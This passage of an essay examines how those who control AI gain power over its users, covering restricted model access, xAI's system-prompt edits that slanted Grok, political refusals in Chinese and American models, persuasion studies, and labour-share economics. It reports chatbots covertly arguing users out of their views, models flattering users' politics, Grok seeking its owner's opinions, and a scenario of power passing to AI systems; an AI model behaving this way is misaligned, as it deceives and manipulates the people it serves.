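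The cost of matching Mythos also fell faster than Leicht expected. After an initial period of free credits, Anthropic planned to charge partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as many tokens, so Sol's output cost about 8 per cent as much on that test (30/125 × 1/3). The public could buy Sol three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One test can't show that the two models are equally useful, and Leicht's point about the newest models still holds.

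The number of people who use AI is weaker evidence against Leicht's prediction than it seems, because many of those billion people use a chatbot with a daily limit, which is close to the restricted access he predicts for the public. Leicht is mainly concerned about access for companies that build products on AI, which need to connect to a model directly and use it heavily.

### What a delay costs, and whom

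There are good security reasons for holding back some models. By early June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and an attacker with the model could have found the same ones. People without access to the model also benefited. For example, a hospital is safer when the maker of its software fixes a flaw. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

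This benefit depends on how much defenders can fix before attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Security therefore justifies delaying access to the most dangerous abilities by months, but not giving some companies a permanent advantage.

How much people lose from a delay depends on what they want the model for. If AI summaries would save a doctor an hour each working day, the doctor loses 45 hours in a nine-week delay. Once the summaries are available, the doctor loses no more time, even if better models exist elsewhere.

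Companies that compete on the quality of their AI lose more, because they fall behind again with each new model. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, a company that is always L months behind can give AI tasks only 2^(−L/5.5) times as long as the leaders can, which is 77 per cent as long with a nine-week lag, 60 per cent with four months and 32 per cent with nine months. A rival's head start can decide who wins a customer or patents a drug first. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's first partners and received free credits to use Mythos Preview, while smaller competitors had no access to it.

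Even a short delay in access can matter when there is a deadline. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model just before an election. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had, because the government has not published its framework for choosing partners.

People outside the United States also cannot vote for the government that may cut them off. The Lisbon hospital could have switched from Fable 5 to an older Claude model in June, but it had no say in the order. Leicht suggests that US allies offer cheap energy for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off power to its data centres. Leicht expects the industry to lobby hard against any order from Washington to break such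 a promise. Lobbying might work over months of negotiation, but Anthropic shut off Fable 5 on the day it received its order.

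## Control over the information people get from AI

People with full access to a chatbot still don't decide what information it gives them. According to premise 2 of the soft prison argument, controllers can set the content of access as well as its price and terms. A controller can shape the informational benefits of AI by choosing what a model's answers include or omit, by giving some people better answers than others, or by withholding what it learns from users' conversations and from its unreleased models.

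### Power over people and power to achieve things

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes two meanings of power. "Power to" is the ability to get things done. "Power over" is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't. She can harm or benefit him directly, change his options, or influence his beliefs and desires.

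AI can give people more power to do things while also giving companies more power over them. A patient who can't afford a specialist can use a chatbot to understand her test results, but the company behind the chatbot gains some power over her because she will probably act on the answer. Lazar treats the power to do things as a matter of sharing society's benefits fairly, and thinks power over people raises separate moral questions.

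He measures power over people by its degree (how much it can change), its scope (how much of a person's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). A general-purpose chatbot has a wide scope, since the same person may ask it about medicine, work and politics. It can also reach a huge number of people. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users.

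### How xAI changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Like other developers, xAI gives its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing the prompt is quick and cheap, because the company doesn't have to retrain the model. xAI changed Grok's several times in 2025:

- In February, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk, according to PolitiFact.
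- On 14 May, Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It had given the same explanation in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. xAI then published its prompts.
- In early July, after Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", xAI told it to assume that some media information was biased, according to Fortune (2025). The new prompt also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok went on to praise Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the change.
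- On 11 July, xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Four days later it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok, under its successive prompts, 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt but named the left under the July prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

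FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly those on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The slant therefore came largely from the prompt, and Musk's company could adjust the slant within days, though not precisely.

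Grok could also favour its owner's views without being told to. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about an issue, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI responded by adding another line to the prompt, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis (reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

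Publishing the prompts made such changes easier to spot, but only when xAI published all of them. Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies did not appear in the published history.

### What Chinese models leave out

Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Services must also register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to the research institute CEIAS.

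Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for the Western models. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so technical weakness can't fully explain it. But Pan and Xu caution that a comparison made at one point in time can't prove government pressure caused it.

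*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the political element more carefully by giving ten models requests that differed only in their setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more often when a request would help people act together, even to demonstrate peacefully in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring crowds together.

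The gap between China and other settings appeared even in open-weight models. Liu and colleagues point out that if a developer trains a restriction into a model's parameters, every copy carries it. So a newspaper in Nairobi that runs its own copy of a Chinese model is safe from an overnight change like the one xAI made to Grok, but its copy may contain omissions trained in before release. The newspaper can retrain its copy to remove them only if it knows what is missing.

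American models have similar problems. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models with identical prompts, sent from Australia, about countries with strict speech laws and countries with freer ones. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as if the laws of countries such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia applied to users elsewhere. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that the American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

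People who don't control a chatbot can still influence its answers. Run for Something, an American organisation that supports liberal candidates, has built a system to help these candidates shape how chatbots describe them. Its chief technology officer thinks candidates have "more control than they realize", according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026).

### Who gets the better answer

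Companies can serve people differently even when nobody loses access, most obviously based on whether they pay. In July 2025, free users of Grok got Grok 3, while only paying subscribers could use Grok 4, according to the system prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025).

Whether a chatbot answers a political question can also depend on the language it is asked in. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a test in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. Only Russians who read English could get around this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages. It adds that some refusals may be honest, since a model may lack information about who the person is.

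Timoneda tested whether a user's politics also affected how AI systems responded. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT moved towards every user's views, Google's Gemma refused to answer any user, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else.

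It is hard to say which of these users got the best service. Someone who hears their own opinion repeated may be pleased but has learned little. A larger problem is that none of these users could see how the system treated the others. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion, though its average position was unchanged. An audit of average positions alone would have missed this change.

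### What only the company learns

When a chatbot refuses a request, only the user sees the refusal, as Liu and colleagues observe, whereas other people can notice and count deleted social media posts. A company that records its chatbot's conversations can count all the refusals. It can also learn what millions of people worry about, which answers satisfy them and which arguments change their minds.

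The scripted user in each of Timoneda's conversations ended by asking the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems could infer the user's general outlook from opinions mentioned in passing, and Grok went on to adjust its answers about gun control, which the user had not brought up before.

Companies can also run experiments on their users. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds, without telling them, to see whether the tone of their own posts would change. The effect was tiny. Lazar cites the study as an example of the huge social experiments that let companies keep refining how they influence people. Outsiders can't tell how much AI companies learn this way, because the companies hold the records.

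Unreleased models give their developers a different kind of private knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview had found software flaws before Anthropic announced the model. A developer could likewise be the first to know that a new model was unusually persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Outsiders can make such comparisons only for models that developers let them use.

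### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift in agreement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

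| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own conversations.

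AI seems to win by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

In the final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

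When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get that much attention from a voter. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on this scale outside experiments.

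### Hidden and open influence

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention and could use it to try to change their political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

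Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them could show a difference of 0.034 by chance, so the true effect of covert argument may be zero or a few times larger than measured.

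Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation. This makes the most familiar fear, a chatbot that slips propaganda into everyday tasks, less worrying. But Lazar notes that a small influence on each person can add up to a lot of power over a population. Suppose 10 million people vote in an evenly divided referendum and 4 million of them use the same chatbot. If it persuades 1 per cent of its users to switch to the same side, those 40,000 people give that side a win by 80,000 votes. To do this, whoever controls the chatbot would need a close vote, a large share of voters using the chatbot, and the luck not to get caught.

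Open persuasion is much stronger, but people can resist it if they know that the chatbot is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling participants about this purpose reduced the chatbot's effect on every issue. A simpler label made little difference.

The greater risk may therefore come from conversations that are open about the subject but not about the company's aims. Someone might ask a chatbot to explain both sides of a proposed tax. The chatbot answers at length, and the user doesn't know that the company has told it to make a better case for one side. Because the user asked for the argument, it has a chance to persuade them, and they have had no warning that would weaken its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that,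 even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Researchers' dependence on the companies

Most public evidence about this influence comes from researchers who rely on the companies for access or information. The New York Times could recreate older versions of Grok because xAI sold direct access to the model and the old prompts were available. If xAI had withheld either, readers would have had only scattered screenshots as evidence.

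*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as compute, data, funding and access to models. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

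Companies often give researchers free credits to use their models, but they can withdraw the credits. They also decide whether researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which many rigorous tests require, or see only its answers. Researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, and they may avoid findings that would annoy the company. Adan and colleagues assessed what evaluators could do, so their work doesn't establish how often companies have suppressed results.

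Open-weight models ease the problem because researchers can repeat a test years later. Even with closed models, outsiders can learn a good deal by testing them repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. Some companies now let selected evaluators work on the inside, on terms the companies negotiate.

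### Comparing models

Users who distrust one chatbot can ask another. This worked with Grok, whose July answers looked odd beside those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Comparison also works fairly well on settled facts, since five of the six systems Timoneda tested did not change their answers on climate change and Nazism to suit the user's politics. An owner who made a chatbot deny a well-known fact would therefore risk users finding the correct answer elsewhere.

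Comparing models' answers is less useful when several models leave out the same thing, as the Oversight Board's tests suggest they sometimes do. It also fails when each model agrees with the user, who may mistake their answers for independent opinions. People may also see little reason to check. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. It suggests that products could show several perspectives side by side, but notes that little research has examined whether this would help.

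AI also gives many people knowledge they could not otherwise get. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, without being instructed to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as an AI that was instructed to persuade. Only an AI that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse.

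These results are hard to reconcile with *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026), which puts the probability that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". AI that can talk people out of false beliefs by giving them facts has obvious democratic uses. But Komaitis is right that whoever controls AI influences which answers people see and which trade-offs stay hidden. If facts change minds, a controller can protect a belief by having its model leave out the facts that count against it.

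People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would often get no advice without a chatbot, so it makes sense for them to use one even though it's imperfect. They can catch some errors by asking a second chatbot. But if both leave out the same treatment or legal right, the user would probably need an expert to point out the omission.

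## Whether people could still demand a share if AI replaced their work

Premise 3 of the soft prison argument is that most people will lose the power to demand a share of what AI produces once it replaces their work. Premise 4 is that controllers will then decide how well everyone else lives. Economic theory gives some idea of how much workers would still earn. Whether people could demand more is a political question, since people without jobs can still vote, own shares or protest.

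### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which here means anything people have built that helps produce things, such as factories, chips and software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American labour share has been around 60 per cent for more than a century.

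Whether that continues depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, σ is 2, and if they use only 5 per cent more, it is 0.5.

Stiefenhofer's formula for flexible substitution, with capital K in place of AI labour and L still standing for human labour, gives output Y as

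Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant α sets the weight of capital. If workers and owners each earn what an extra unit of their input adds to output, the labour share is

(1 − α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

Suppose α is 1/3 and each worker starts with one unit of capital. Output per worker is then 1, and workers get 67 per cent of it. If capital per worker rises to 100 and σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and K^ρ is 10, so output per worker is (10/3 + 2/3)² = 16. The labour share falls to 17 per cent, but the wage quadruples from 0.67 to 2.67. The table gives the result for other values of σ.

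| σ | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.2 times as high | Falls by 98% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 67% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 16 | 17% | 4 times as high | 40 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 2% | Unchanged | 100 times as high |

When σ is below 1, owners as a group lose by accumulating capital, because machines are of little use without people to work with them. When σ is above 1, owners gain far more than workers, though workers may gain too. Workers can therefore live more comfortably while their share of the economy shrinks, even though nobody in the example loses a job.

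The same formula gives the share of output that would be lost if all workers went on strike. With σ at 2 and one unit of capital per worker, output would fall from 1 to (1/3)² = 0.11, a loss of 89 per cent. With 100 units per worker, the loss would be 31 per cent. With 10,000 units, it would be only 4 per cent, even though the wage would be 34 times its original level. Workers would then be rich but have almost no power, as premise 3 implies.

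Wages can also fall. The example changes only the amount of capital, but AI could also take over tasks that only people could do before, which would raise α in the formula. If α rises to 0.95 while capital per worker is 100, output reaches 91 but the wage drops to 0.48, below the 0.67 that workers earned at the start. Kulveit and colleagues show a similar path, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

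### Trammell and Patel's forecast

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will eventually drive labour's share of income towards zero. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. When rich people accumulated more capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages, so this source of inequality corrected itself.

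They expect full automation to end that correction. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every good or service either can be automated or has a close substitute that can. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them. Adding robots would then raise robot owners' income, and no shortage of workers would hold it back. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

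Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, partly by importing equipment and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. If machines could do the work anywhere, a large workforce would no longer attract investment.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a falling labour share need not reach zero. He sees two ways it could reach zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have an advantage. Or capital could keep growing for ever, which would require investors to find each additional machine worth buying, however many already exist. To be worth buying, a machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and compensate investors for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because newer models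 replace it, and investors want 3 per cent on top, each new machine must earn 33 per cent a year.

In the formula, with σ at 2 and output measured per year, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 33 per cent, falls to 13 per cent at 100 units of capital per worker, and never drops below 11 per cent. If investors accept a 10 per cent return, they keep adding capital indefinitely and the labour share shrinks towards zero. If they require 20 per cent, they stop at about 6 units per worker, where the labour share is 44 per cent.

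Premise 3 does not require a labour share of zero, which Albrecht rightly considers an extreme case. He thinks capital's share could plausibly reach 70 or 80 per cent, and workers would then have much less leverage than they have today, though still a good deal. His argument about obsolescence also supports both sides, because the rapid progress that makes old machines worthless makes new ones more productive.

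### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why people who lose economic leverage might also lose political influence. In their view, governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether they stay in power. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. Once AI does the work, the government gains more from data centres and power stations than from schools.

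Drago and Laine's model for this is the rentier state, a country whose government relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for AI to provide a similar share. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country.

They also mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for their theory, because untapped minerals produce no revenue and decades of war would have impoverished the country anyway.

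Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor around 1970, had long-serving autocrats, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor while the president's circle kept the money.

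This supports premise 4. Two rulers with similar incomes could choose whether to provide for their people, and the death rate in one country became 12 times that in the other. But Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did, so kindness alone does not explain the choice.

Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would survive advanced AI, because surveillance could identify rebels early and armed drones could defeat them. They also note that a regime that gave in to popular pressure could return to repression once the pressure was gone.

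### Norway and Kuwait

Norway has done far better than most oil states. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians can vote out the government that controls it. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and competent civil service that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a study by economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

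That is encouraging for countries such as the United States, where AI is arriving in an established democracy, but less so for people in autocracies. Some researchers doubt that oil generally makes countries less democratic. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such overall tendency.

But Norway has never been in the situation premise 3 describes. Most of its government's revenue comes from outside the oil industry, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, army and tax office. A government that neglected them would soon run short of money and staff. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a large windfall while it still needs its citizens, but it is unknown whether one would continue to do so if it no longer needed them.

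Kuwait is closer to a soft prison. Foreigners do most private-sector work, and oil pays for a generous welfare state for citizens, who pay no income tax. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. Kuwaitis' votes and comfortable living did not prevent any of this. Unlike people in a soft prison, Kuwaitis could in principle take over the jobs foreigners do.

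### How one loss of power leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. They say people keep large institutions roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly as a side effect of the institutions needing them. Armies need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments need officials, who might object to an order. Ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. AI could weaken this second kind of influence everywhere at once, because it could do the work of soldiers, officials and writers.

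People normally use one institution to correct another, so if companies stopped paying wages, voters could ask the state to tax the companies and send everyone money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who once funded the state would then depend on it for their income, which would shift leverage from them to the state. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and on media that made the new arrangement seem natural.

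Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the absolute kind, people struggle to obtain food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. A soft prison would be a case of relative disempowerment, except that Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to the AI systems themselves.

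Their account explains how losses could reinforce one another, but it gives no estimate of how fast this would happen or how likely it is. It may also underrate politicians' incentive to promise protection from AI, which can win votes from people whatever they contribute to the economy. That incentive lasts only if votes still decide who governs, which depends heavily on whether the police and armed forces would accept an election that removes a president.

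Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that people could still demand a share. They argue that political power can come from being able to do damage as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may make dangerous weapons available to more people. They hope societies can find a form of this power mild enough to be safe but strong enough to give everyone a say. They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced the exercise people used to get at work.

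A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on the essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If citizens could use these weapons to threaten the state, rulers would have a reason to keep the population small and closely watched. This second argument is stronger. A government would try hard to take such weapons away from its citizens, and most citizens would want it to.

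### Work that stays human

People might keep their economic leverage because other people want what only a human can offer. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a newsletter essay replying to Trammell and Patel, points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent did two centuries later. Machines took over farm work, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as podcasting. The essay predicts that people will still prefer human performers, artists and lovers, and that cheap AI art will make human art more valuable.

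This preference for human work could support the labour share even if machines did everything else perfectly. Suppose people always spend 30 per cent of their income on things they value only if a person provides them. Then about 30 per cent of income goes to the people who provide them, however many robots there are. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend a larger part of their income on human work, which could even raise the labour share. Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning, so their forecast depends on buyers regarding the machine-made version as a fairly close substitute.

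Drago and Laine reply that customers also need money. Most parents would want a human teacher, but parents without jobs can't pay for one, and the state would have less reason to pay. This is a serious problem if the customers are other workers who have lost their incomes, but less so if owners of capital spend heavily on human services or if taxes keep money in ordinary people's hands.

Even if such work pays well, it may not give people much power. A strike by every singer, priest and football player would not shut down a data centre or stop food deliveries, whereas workers in 1900 could halt an economy within weeks. So human work could prevent poverty while leaving premise 3 largely true.

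Stratechery also doubts that ownership would matter if robots met every material need. That may address the worry about poverty, but someone would still control the robots and could change the terms on which they provided for everyone else.

### Living on dividends

If most people owned a reasonable share of the capital, they could lose their wages and still be well off. In the example with σ at 2, income per worker rises from 1 to 16, so someone with an average amount of capital would have 16 times the income. Dividends also don't depend on whether anyone needs the shareholder's work, and courts protect shares as property.

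At present, ownership is far too unequal for this. Trammell and Patel report how the public company shares held by American households were distributed in 2023:

| Households by wealth | Part of all shares owned |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Suppose people in the example all earn the same wage but own capital in these proportions. At the start, the average income of the richest 1 per cent is about 28 times that of the poorest half. When capital per worker reaches 100, the ratio is about 246 to 1, although the income of the poorest half has more than quadrupled.

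Many poorer households own assets, but about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in real estate. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, since it contributes nothing to making chips or robots. They add that the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, where small investors can't buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public goes against that trend, but investors who buy at a valuation of more than $1 trillion will already be paying for much of the growth they hope for.

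Shares also protect people only as long as the law upholds shareholders' rights. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people in these debates often leave crucial assumptions unstated, such as the assumption that human owners will keep control of very capable AI. Stratechery finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys today's property laws. If those laws last, wider ownership would be one of the strongest answers to premise 4, because shareholders have a claim to the income, whereas welfare recipients may have only a promise of support.

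### Jobs in late 2026

AI has not yet made workers unnecessary in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A year earlier it was 4.5 per cent. Part of the latest fall came from 178,000 people leaving the workforce, but there is little sign that they left because they had given up on finding work. The number of people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs fell by 120,000 to 328,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

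Hiring was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. Over the year they added about 70,000 a month, compared with fewer than 10,000 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because immigration has fallen and many older workers are retiring.

AI has created some of the new jobs. Spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Between January and October, construction firms added 95,000 jobs, and factories added 101,000 after cutting 113,000 in 2025. For now, many builders and electricians earn more because companies want more AI. Demand for their work could fade once construction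 slows.

Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first stop hiring junior office staff, then work their way up. Slow hiring with few layoffs fits that pattern, but trade policy and high interest rates could also explain it. November's job losses were largest in hotels, restaurants and bars, which cut more than 26,000 jobs, followed by transport and warehousing. Drago and Laine did not expect these jobs to go first.

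Employment figures are also a poor test of the labour share. In the example, the share falls from 67 to 17 per cent even though everyone still has a job. Pay is a better guide, and hourly wages rose by only 3 per cent in the year to November, the smallest increase in almost six years. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has recently risen to as much as 44 per cent in American business outside farming, above its historical range of 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries. AI may have had little to do with that rise. But if premise 3 is coming true, the effects will probably appear in wages and profits before unemployment.

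### The November midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether technology wealth can already overrule voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million.

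Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates and 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how backing likely winners inflates a group's record. For instance, candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

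The AI industry did poorly in races where money might have changed the result. An ally of Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost, even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups, counted together, had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next day, though most of the groups' money came from crypto.

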